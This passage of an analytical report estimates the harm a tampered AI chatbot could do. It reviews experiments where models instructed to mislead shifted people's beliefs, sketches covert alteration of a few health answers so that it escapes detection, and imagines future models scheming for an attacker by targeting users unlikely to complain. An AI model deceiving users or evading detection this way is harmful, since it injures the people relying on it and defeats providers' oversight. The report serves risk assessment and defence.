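Practice Fusion's alert could affect only the treatment of pain, and Volkswagen's software only exhaust emissions. A chatbot answers questions about medicines, electrical wiring, tax and thousands of other things, so whoever altered it could choose the subject where bad advice would do the most damage. Covering more subjects also creates more chances for a mistake that reveals the change, as happened with Grok's May 2025 edit.

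Tampering is also easier to prove in older software. The opioid menu was the same list for every doctor, so prosecutors could reproduce it in the court file. A chatbot's answer changes with the wording of the question and often varies even when the wording is the same, so a single answer, good or bad, proves very little. To prove tampering, investigators would probably need saved copies of the weights and prompts, along with records of the system's answers at the time. The provider holds most of this evidence, which is a serious problem if the provider did the tampering.

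Chatbot users have an advantage over the doctors and drivers because they can question the software. The menu gave doctors no way to check why it included opioids for a patient with moderate pain. Chatbot users can ask for a source, describe the same problem differently, or ask for the chatbot's reasons, as users did when they uncovered Grok's February 2025 edit. This works less well if the change also affects the follow-up answers. A model that recommends ibuprofen to a man on warfarin could also give him a fluent explanation of why it is safe, so he would do better to ask for a source and read it himself.

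## Experiments on whether people follow wrong AI advice

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing a reversed chatbot on people. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue either for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false, so a model that argued for a theory was nearly always misleading the participant.

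These experiments mainly measured belief. A reversed chatbot would do harm only if people also chose a wrong answer and acted on it. Other researchers have measured those later steps. A large effect on one step does not guarantee a large effect on the next.

### Changing beliefs

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had been trained further to remove nearly all its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. These effects did not differ significantly in size, so the truth had no detectable advantage on average. However, the truth more often produced large changes in belief, with shifts of 40 points or more in 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory and 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. When arguing for the theory, the model mostly persuaded people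 that the theory might be true.

People rated the misleading model higher than the honest one for the strength of its arguments and for telling them something new. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more after talking to the misleading model. But when Costello and colleagues combined all four experiments and counted only the conversations in which the model followed its instructions, the honest model got slightly better ratings. A provider that relied on satisfaction scores, as OpenAI did when it released its flattering version of GPT-4o, might well fail to notice that its model had started misleading people.

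The false beliefs were easy to correct in the first experiment. At the end, the researchers told people that the model had misled them, and an AI rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. A correction would probably work less well after a reversal. People in the experiment heard the correction within minutes, and it addressed the exact claims they had heard. After a reversal, a provider would have to reach its users days or weeks later, and many of them might no longer trust its chatbot. Practice Fusion's doctors also kept prescribing more long-acting opioids after the alert had gone.

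The safeguards in the standard version of GPT-4o made almost no difference. In the second experiment, that model argued for the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where the researchers asked it to, and raised belief by 11.9 points.

A short added instruction to use only accurate arguments had a much larger effect. The rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while the case against the theories still lowered belief by about 11. In about 15 per cent of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and it often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. In the rest, it could still mislead people with few false claims by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A chatbot could mislead the man on warfarin in the same way by telling him, truthfully, that millions of people take ibuprofen without trouble.

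The fourth experiment compared newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14.0 points, because it followed the instruction to mislead in only 21 per cent of conversations and usually argued the other side. A developer can therefore train a model to resist a hostile system prompt. Such training offers less protection against someone who can change the weights, since further training had already removed the safeguards from the GPT-4o used in the first experiment. The instruction to be accurate offers even less protection, because anyone who can edit the system prompt can delete it.

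In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After an honest conversation, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a misleading one, it rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither rise was quite statistically significant. The people who were misled changed their beliefs much more than what they were willing to say in public.

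That gap should limit how far false claims spread from one person to another, but it may not protect the person who asked the AI. People risk their reputation when they post a dubious claim, but not when they take a tablet at home, where nobody sees them.

All four experiments recruited people who were already unsure, which probably made the effects larger than they would be in the general public. This bias matters less for questions about medicines, because people who ask a chatbot about them are often unsure too. Conspiracy theories also have a bad reputation, which may have made participants more wary than they would be when asking about painkillers.

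### Would people give up on an assistant that was always wrong?

A total reversal would give users many chances to notice the system's errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from such errors. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true.

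In the first four conversations, the assistant was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded participants in the fifth conversation.

| Last question | Feedback | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
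|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the person was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the person was confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

When people got no feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce their trust in the assistant. With feedback, they learned to distrust it, but not completely. On questions they were very unsure about, 61 per cent switched their answers, which is less alarming than it looks because about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. On questions they were confident about, 21 per cent switched, compared with about 3 per cent expected by chance, but too few people switched for a statistically clear result.

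The 67 per cent is the most troubling figure for a selective reversal, because these people had been right, and on average 95 per cent sure of it, before they switched to the wrong answer given by an assistant with a perfect record. A chatbot that gave good answers about everything except one class of medicines would build up a similar record. A saboteur who altered only a few answers would therefore keep users' trust, and would also make the change harder for testers to find.

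The experiment gave immediate and indisputable feedback, which the man on warfarin would not get. People can miss even clear results. Digital Health Insights reports an experiment in which doctors failed to notice that a treatment was useless, although patients who received it healed no more often than patients who did not.

If a reversal were obvious, people would also get good feedback from other sources, such as the news. When Grok began answering unrelated questions with posts about South Africa, the press reported it within a day, and any user who read the news learned that the system was faulty. The experiment had no equivalent of news reports, friends or a second chatbot, so it probably overstates how long people would keep relying on a system that was wrong about everything. The press might not notice a disguised change on a single subject.

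Some people noticed that the assistant was wrong and trusted it anyway. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, people's first conversation was about a question they felt sure of. When the assistant disagreed with them, it won them over 88 per cent of the time if it was right and 54 per cent of the time if it was wrong, so they had some ability to detect a falsehood. But resisting false claims early on did not make them warier in the last conversation. Participants who did get feedback rated the always-wrong assistant at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, and it still won over 61 per cent of them.

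Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* why those two results can both be true. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so people who distrust a system may still rely on it to save time or effort. If a company's surveys showed that trust had fallen, users might still be taking the system's advice.

Participants were also poor at telling sabotage from error. After seeing the correct answers, those who had used the always-wrong assistant thought it about as likely that it had made mistakes as that somebody had told it to mislead them. Users of a reversed chatbot might therefore report its bad answers as ordinary mistakes, making it harder for the provider to recognise an attack.

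People were best protected against false claims when they were confident in the right answer. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a true claim was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than a false one when the listener was 90 per cent confident in the opposite answer. At 50 per cent confidence, the difference was about one point. Most people consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, so they are unlikely to have this protection. People who rated themselves as experts in a subject were no harder to mislead about it, while those who enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more resistant.

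In the last experiment, the researchers compared GPT-5 with human advisers. People agreed with the model in 83 per cent of all conversations and with the human advisers in 65 per cent. The model had this lead from the first conversation, before it had any track record. People seem to trust an AI system a good deal at the start and lose that trust only when something proves the system wrong.

Several features of these experiments probably exaggerate the danger. The participants in the first three were students who earned nothing for correct answers, and the questions were tricky by design. Someone deciding what to swallow has more reason to be careful. On the other hand, the instructions warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically. Chatbots often carry a similar warning, but *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and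 O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how users handle false answers, concludes that general warnings have weak and mixed effects.

The review found better evidence for citing sources, which makes an answer easier to check. Explanations can backfire by making people more likely to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong. A reversed chatbot could cite sources that did not support its claims, and only readers who opened them would notice.

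### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Trained professionals ought to be harder to mislead than students, but their mistakes affect more people. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI and judging its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One group received sound suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

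Doctors given sound suggestions scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed suggestions scored 73.3 per cent. The first group's top diagnosis was correct 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.1 per cent for the second group. The second group received flawed suggestions on only three of its six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, wrong advice lowered the share of correct diagnoses by about 29 percentage points in the cases where it appeared. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician, so the effect on doctors who read the flawed suggestions may have been larger.

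The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice as well as belief in bad advice. The comparison is still reasonable for estimating the effect of a reversal, because doctors who had come to depend on a sound system would lose its help just as they began to receive bad suggestions. It does not show that they would do worse than doctors who had never used AI.

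The estimate is imprecise because the trial included only 44 doctors. After statistical adjustment, the loss in the reasoning score was 14.0 points, with a 95 per cent range of 8.3 to 19.7. Small trials are also more likely to attract attention when their results are striking, so the true effect may be smaller.

The vignette trial could overstate or understate the risk in practice. In a hospital, test results, colleagues or the patient's progress can reveal a wrong first diagnosis before it does lasting harm, and the trial included none of these checks. But the doctors were in a trial and had learned to evaluate AI output critically, and those given flawed suggestions saw errors in half of their cases. A busy doctor who saw one error in a thousand cases would have less reason to be suspicious.

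A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a nudge could make doctors less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In it, 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six vignettes with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and half of the suggestions were wrong. Some of the doctors also saw the nudge, which told them how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and marked each suggestion with a score and a red, amber or green light. The score and light were based on the average rating of three models from different families. Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

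This automates asking several companies' models the same question, so the doctor doesn't have to decide when to check. But someone other than the altered model's provider would have to supply the lights, because whoever altered the model might otherwise be able to turn them all green.

Wrong AI advice has misled radiologists far more badly than it misled the doctors in Pakistan. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to win the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

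| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the errors followed a run of correct advice, much as they would in a selective reversal. However, the radiologists had no patients waiting for a result, and the suggestions came from the researchers rather than a working product.

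*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, describes a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which researchers showed lay people and primary care clinicians pictures of skin conditions, together with an AI system's diagnosis. Some people also saw an explanation written by a language model. Lay people accepted these explanations whether they were right or wrong, found vague ones more convincing, and became more confident in their wrong answers. The wrong suggestions did not mislead the clinicians, who did best when they saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation.

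Orson Xu, the study's lead author, thinks clinicians resisted because they already had a diagnosis in mind and compared the AI's answer with it, whereas lay people used its explanation to form an opinion. That fits the study's finding that people deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. It would also explain why the people who performed worst without AI deferred to it most.

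It is harder to explain why the radiologists and the doctors in Pakistan did not resist in the same way. They may have looked at the AI's suggestion before making up their own minds, or their cases may have been harder for them. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. None of the studies tested these factors across all the groups, so we don't know why the results differ. The safest interpretation is that expertise protects doctors on problems they can solve alone, but much less on those they need help with, which are also the ones they are most likely to bring to an AI system.

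In the skin study, lay people only had to say whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians had to list the diseases that a picture might show. The result for lay people is still more relevant to a public chatbot, and it agrees with what Jones and colleagues found among students.

### From answers to actions

People who give a wrong answer in an experiment may still behave sensibly at home. The best recent study of what people do afterwards is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether they had followed its advice.

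About 76 per cent of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 73 per cent of those who had talked about health. An automated rater classed some advice as high-stakes because it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. People reported following this advice more than 60 per cent of the time, not noticeably less often than other advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62 per cent said they had done what the chatbot suggested. People were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, although this correlation does not prove that surprise was the cause.

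These figures are probably too high to apply directly to dangerous advice, because a suggestion to take more walks is easier to accept than one that contradicts a doctor. They also rely on self-reports, and people may misremember or want to seem diligent. In a comparison group that only chatted about hobbies, 60 per cent also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, which suggests that much of it was easy to follow or close to what they would have done anyway. The researchers also screened every message and replaced any that looked harmful, so nobody had the chance to follow bad advice.

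However, disguised harmful advice would look like ordinary advice when a person decided whether to follow it. Participants in the study were also told to treat the chatbot with caution, and each had just one conversation with it. When the model had some personal details about the user, the share of participants who reported following its advice rose from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. A chatbot with months of information about someone's circumstances might have more influence.

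Studies that observed behaviour directly have found smaller and less consistent effects. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people who discussed a charitable donation with an AI adviser found it more rational, trustworthy and convincing than a human one, but their donations were no different from those of people who talked to a human or to nobody. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio, received an AI recommendation and chose again. People who started one unit further from the recommendation than others ended up about 0.93 units further from it, so the advice had little effect. The figure would have been 0.5 if everyone had moved halfway towards the recommendation. Adding a written rationale made no detectable difference.

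AI has changed behaviour more when researchers gave it the goal of getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Effects on people's opinions did not predict effects on signing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI changed attitudes by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did, and that it also outperformed them on donations of real money.

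The petition result suggests that a 13-point change in belief may not mean a 13-point change in conduct. In that experiment, the conversations that taught people the most also changed their opinions the most, but did not produce the most signatures.

Experiments on donations and petitions are also an imperfect guide to medical advice, because they tested whether people would do something they might never have considered. A man with a sore back has already decided to take a painkiller, so a reversed answer would only have to change which one he takes. That should take less persuasion, so the donation experiments probably understate the risk to him. Pension choices are a closer comparison, since people had to choose something anyway, but many had a first choice of their own that they may have been reluctant to give up.

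Some chatbot advice also fails to affect people's decisions. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading AI models to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario and what to do about it. The participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their ordinary resources. If some good advice has no effect, the same is presumably true of some bad advice.

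No study has measured how many people would take a dangerous step because a trusted chatbot recommended it, and researchers could not ethically give patients harmful advice to find out. The nearest evidence from real treatment involves older machines. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a form of irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent this led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm and prevent clots. Those clinicians could have checked the machine's reading against the trace itself, whereas someone asking a chatbot about painkillers may have only the leaflet in the packet to check the answer against.

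## Usage figures and a worked estimate of the harm

A chatbot could do serious damage even if people acted on its wrong answers far less often than clinicians acted on wrong ECG readings, because its wrong answers would reach many more people.

### How many people one change could reach

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of whom pay for it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Chinese by DoNews in December 2026 (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). The total was about 900 million in February. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that the last 200 million arrived within two months. Google's Gemini app passed one billion users in October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), but that is a monthly count, so it includes people who open the app only occasionally.

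The best count of messages dates from July 2025. According to Panto, a software vendor, the OpenAI-backed study *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Prompts Climbs to 2.5 Billion Daily Prompts* gives a matching daily figure and adds that 330 million of those messages came from the United States. If today's users each send as many, ChatGPT answers about 4.4 billion messages a day. The true number could be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up. It could also be lower if the newest users send fewer messages than the early ones did.

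One brand can include several models, which limits how many users a change to any one of them would reach. Since 9 October, free Gemini accounts have had only Flash-Lite, Google's lightest model, while consumers have to pay for Gemini 4 Argon. Altering Argon would therefore not affect anyone with a free account. Only about one in twelve ChatGPT users pays, so the model that free users get probably matters most there too.

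Many people also use these models without opening a chatbot. In June 2026 Google showed an AI Overview, a summary written by its AI, on 39.4 per cent of the desktop searches measured by the research company Comscore, up from 25.8 per cent eleven months earlier (Guaglione, 2026, *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*). Other companies' software also uses Google's models, and Rijo reports that this traffic has reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, more than four times the level of a year earlier. We can't work out from this figure how many people are involved.

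Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, cites a DataReportal estimate that about 1 billion people use standalone AI tools each month, or 1.5 billion including people who use AI features built into other products. The first number looks too low, because ChatGPT alone has more users than that every week. If the ratio between the two numbers is still about right, including built-in features increases the number of users by about half.

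### Is any one system dominant?

ChatGPT is the largest assistant by every measure here, but its lead is shrinking. Comscore tracks between 500,000 and 1 million people who have agreed to take part. Between January and June 2026, ChatGPT's share of their prompts to seven assistants fell from 70 to 50 per cent, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 per cent and Claude's from 2 to 11 per cent (Keys, 2026, *Comscore*).

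These figures cover only the United States, whose users sent about 13 per cent of ChatGPT's messages in July 2025. They are a poor guide to India, which has more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*.

Other measures put ChatGPT's share somewhat lower. Data from the analytics company Apptopia show its share of the chatbot app market falling from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent in the year to January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In a YouGov survey of American users of generative AI, 33.7 per cent preferred ChatGPT and 18.2 per cent Gemini, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*. The market is still concentrated, though. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* cites an estimate that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek accounted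 for nearly 90 per cent of time spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026.

Most people seem to rely on one assistant. Apptopia (2026) found that 86 per cent of American users regularly used a single chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, 11 per cent used two, and 3 per cent used three or more. It counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month. When apps opened just once were included, more people used more than one.

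Nearly all ChatGPT users have another source available. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* puts the overlap between ChatGPT and Google users at 95 per cent. A ChatGPT user who searched Google would get an answer from a company that OpenAI doesn't control. Searching Google would help a Gemini user less, because the summary at the top of the search page also comes from Google's AI.

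The scenario requires a system with enough users for a very low rate of injury to add up to hundreds of deaths, and both ChatGPT and Gemini are easily large enough. No assistant has a monopoly, since people could switch to another if it failed, but the scenario doesn't require one.

### What people ask, and whether they check

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses of ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* classed 5.7 per cent of messages as about health, fitness, beauty or self-care. In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 5 per cent of messages were about healthcare and that over 40 million people asked about it every day.

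Five per cent of 4.4 billion messages a day is 220 million health messages. Many of these, such as requests for a stretching routine, could get a wrong answer without anyone being hurt. However, the share of ChatGPT messages from people over 35 has risen in almost every country in the past year, and older people are more likely to take warfarin or several medicines at once.

A much smaller group is at far greater risk. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. If those rates still hold, the first group numbers 1.8 million people a week and the second 840,000.

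Many people don't seem to check AI answers, though little of the evidence concerns health. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a source inside Google's AI summary in only 1 per cent of visits to pages with such a summary. People may be more careful with medicines than with office work or casual searches, but these figures give no reason to expect that most users would open a source before taking a painkiller.

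### A formula for the harm

The estimate that follows is this reference's own arithmetic, and several of its inputs are guesses. It is more useful for finding out which facts matter than for predicting a number of victims. It starts with the number of altered answers that reach users:

Altered answers delivered = K/r + p·R·L

The provider acts after it receives K reports. If the chance that a user both recognises an altered answer and reports it is r, K reports arrive after an average of K/r altered answers. The service then keeps running for the L days that staff take to find and repair the fault. During that time it delivers p·R altered answers a day, where p is the share of answers altered and R is the total number of answers a day.

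For example, suppose one altered answer in 10,000 leads to a report, and the provider acts after 100 reports. A million altered answers will go out before the provider acts. If the change affects 50,000 answers a day and the repair takes four days, another 200,000 will go out during the repair.

The first term does not contain p, so altering fewer answers only delays the alarm, as it did with random checks by the provider. This is only roughly true, because reports that arrive over months are harder to distinguish from complaints about ordinary mistakes, so K is probably larger for a rare change. On the other hand, a routine update might remove the change before K reports have arrived. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks, although ChatGPT's goblin habit persisted through several new models.

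The estimated number of serious injuries is the number of altered answers multiplied by three fractions: the share of answers that concern serious matters, the share of those that people act on when they would otherwise have done something safer, and the share of those actions that cause a serious injury.

There is no good source for the last of these, but the warfarin example gives an idea of its size. Suppose 3 per cent of people on warfarin have a serious bleed in an average year, and ibuprofen doubles that risk while they take it. Five days of ibuprofen would add 3 per cent × 5/365, or about 0.04 percentage points, to each person's risk. That is about one extra serious bleed for every 2,400 people who follow the advice, and this is one of the more dangerous everyday mistakes with a painkiller.

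### Two cases

In the first case, someone openly reverses everything ChatGPT produces, and OpenAI repairs it within hours. In the second, someone covertly alters between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of ChatGPT's health answers. Both cases use a figure of 4.4 billion answers a day. The low and high columns give the values that lead to less and more harm, respectively.

| Input | Open, low | Open, high | Covert, low | Covert, high |
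|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports needed (K) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an altered answer leads to a report (r) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Share of all answers altered (p) | 100% | 100% | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| Alarm to repair (L) | 2 hours | 12 hours | 1 day | 30 days |
| **Altered answers delivered** | 367 million | 2.3 billion | 230,000 | 166 million |
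| Share on serious matters | 1% | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| Share acted on | 0.1% | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Share of actions causing serious injury | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Serious injuries** | 0.04 | 2,300 | 0.01 | 33,200 |

The repair times are based on past incidents, in which companies corrected some prompts within hours but took weeks to trace obscure faults. Fewer reports may be enough in the covert case because a provider should react quickly to even ten credible complaints about dangerous medical advice. The covert case also has a higher share of serious answers because whoever made the change could choose the subject.

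People would act on fewer of the openly reversed answers because many would be absurd and news of the reversal would spread within hours. For the covert case, the high value of 20 per cent is twice the rate at which wrong heart-trace readings led to unnecessary drugs, but well below the rates at which people in experiments said they had followed a chatbot's harmless advice.

With the low values, probably nobody would be seriously hurt in either case. The high values give 2,300 serious injuries from the open reversal and about 33,000 from the covert one. If one serious injury in ten were fatal, 230 and about 3,300 people would die, so both would count as mass harm. The high results require every input to be at its high value at once, which is unlikely.

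In the open case, the alarm would come after about half an hour in the high version, once 100 million altered answers had gone out, and after two seconds in the low version. Those times are too short because real users need time to read an answer and complain, but an extra hour would add only 183 million answers to the 2.3 billion. The high covert change would last about 75 days, 45 before the alarm and 30 between the alarm and the repair.

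In the high covert case, 20,000 people would have suffered serious injuries by the time of the alarm, but OpenAI would have received only 1,000 reports. At least 19 out of every 20 injured people would therefore not have complained, and no doctor or regulator would have connected their injuries to the AI. That is conceivable for bleeding, which many people on warfarin suffer anyway, but much harder to believe for an unusual injury, such as poisoning by something nobody normally eats.

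The open case may understate the danger to people in crisis, because even a reply that the rest of the public found ridiculous might hurt them. About 130,000 people who show signs of suicidal planning would use ChatGPT during a 12-hour reversal, if their conversations are spread evenly over the week. If one in 1,000 of them came to serious harm that a normal answer would have prevented, that would be another 130 people.

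### Which inputs drive the result

The next table starts from the high results and changes one input at a time to its less harmful value.

| Input changed | Open reversal: 2,300 injuries become | Covert change: 33,200 injuries become |
|---|---|---|
| Reports needed | 2,210 | 13,400 |
| Chance of a report | 2,200 | 13,400 |
| Share of answers altered | Does not change | 21,300 |
| Alarm to repair | 467 | 20,400 |
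| Share on serious matters | 460 | 6,640 |
| Share acted on | 115 | 3,320 |
| Share of actions causing serious injury | 23 | 332 |

For an open reversal, cutting the repair time from 12 hours to two would prevent about four-fifths of the injuries. Better reporting would prevent almost none, because everyone would already know about the reversal. For a covert change, making users a hundred times more likely to report a bad answer would prevent more injuries than cutting the repair time from a month to a day. To reduce both risks, a provider would need a quick rollback and a better way for patients and doctors to report dangerous advice.

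The table can understate how much altering fewer answers would reduce the harm. The formula gives a total of 107 million altered answers, which would take well over a year to reach at 220,000 a day. If a routine update removed the change after ten weeks, only about 15 million would go out, causing around 3,100 injuries.

The last input has the largest effect in both cases, partly because it was given a hundredfold range. It has hardly been measured, so there isn't enough evidence to justify a narrower range. To measure it, researchers would have to find people who acted on a wrong answer and compare their outcomes with those of similar people who got a right answer. Providers have the conversations and hospitals have the medical records, and there are good privacy reasons for keeping the two sets of data apart.

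Lists of incidents can't show how often people are harmed when they act on a wrong answer from an AI. Ibrahim and colleagues had three AI models search 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, for cases in which people had relied on AI without adequate checking. The number of such cases has risen as more people use AI. But the database includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and nobody knows how many times people acted on a wrong answer without being hurt.

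### Ordinary errors and the cost of switching off

ChatGPT already gives some dangerous answers, and replacing one of these with another adds no harm. If 1 per cent of the altered answers would have been dangerously wrong anyway, the high covert result falls from 33,200 injuries to about 32,900.

Ordinary errors are more useful as a check on the other inputs. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer to 1 per cent of health questions today, it would give 2.2 million dangerous answers a day, the same number as in the high estimate for a covert change. With the other high values, these errors would seriously injure 440 people a day, or about 160,000 a year.

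No published count of injuries comes anywhere near that number. Perhaps ChatGPT's error rate is far below 1 per cent, or its accidental errors are much less dangerous than deliberate ones. The injuries may also be happening but be too scattered for anyone to notice. But the simplest explanation is that people follow dangerous advice less often, or come to less harm from it, than the high values imply, in which case 33,000 is too high as well.

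A provider that couldn't find a covert change might have to take the service offline, which would also do some harm. Good answers presumably prevent some injuries, for instance by persuading a person with chest pain to call an ambulance. Suppose one health answer in 50 leads someone to do something safer than they otherwise would have, and one in 100,000 of those decisions prevents a serious injury. A day without ChatGPT would then result in 44 serious injuries that it would have prevented. Both rates are guesses, so the estimate is only as reliable as they are. ChatGPT was partly unavailable for many hours on 10 June 2025, but there seems to be no published estimate of the effect on people's health.

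Shutting the system down could easily do more damage than the fault. Each day offline would remove 220 million health answers, whereas a covert change, in the high case, would corrupt 2.2 million. A complete shutdown would be the better choice only if an altered answer did more than about 100 times as much harm as an ordinary answer does good. That could well be true if the altered answers concerned blood thinners and most of the others concerned skin cream.

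The provider would have milder options, such as restoring an older model or refusing questions about one class of medicines until it found the cause. Individual users could also switch to another assistant within minutes. A hospital or company that had built its software on the model's API might need days to replace it, and Rijo's figures on Google's API traffic suggest that this kind of dependence is growing fast. None of this justifies keeping a totally reversed system running, because shutting it down would not deprive users of any good answers.

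### Agents and far more capable systems

This arithmetic assumes that a person has to act on each answer and that each bad decision hurts about one person. Neither assumption holds for agents. Deleting a single database could disrupt treatment for thousands of patients, while a million other bad actions might only waste someone's time. Multiplying the number of actions by an average injury rate would therefore give a nearly meaningless estimate.

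The formula also counts harm only until the repair, but flaws that a coding agent had planted in other software would remain after the agent was fixed. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, spies who had already spent billions of dollars attacking thousands of programs separately corrupt one agent instead. The harm would depend much more on which systems contained the flaws than on the number of flawed lines of code.

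The formula would also fail for a far more capable system, because it treats the chance of a report and the share of advice that people follow as fixed numbers. A system that could judge its users well might give bad advice only to people who were likely to follow it and unlikely to complain, which would raise the share followed and lower the chance of a report. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of their time lacked the intelligence and awareness of their situation to scheme for an attacker, but that later ones might soon have both. Such a system might also do harm through hacking, research or control of machines, without giving anyone advice they could doubt.
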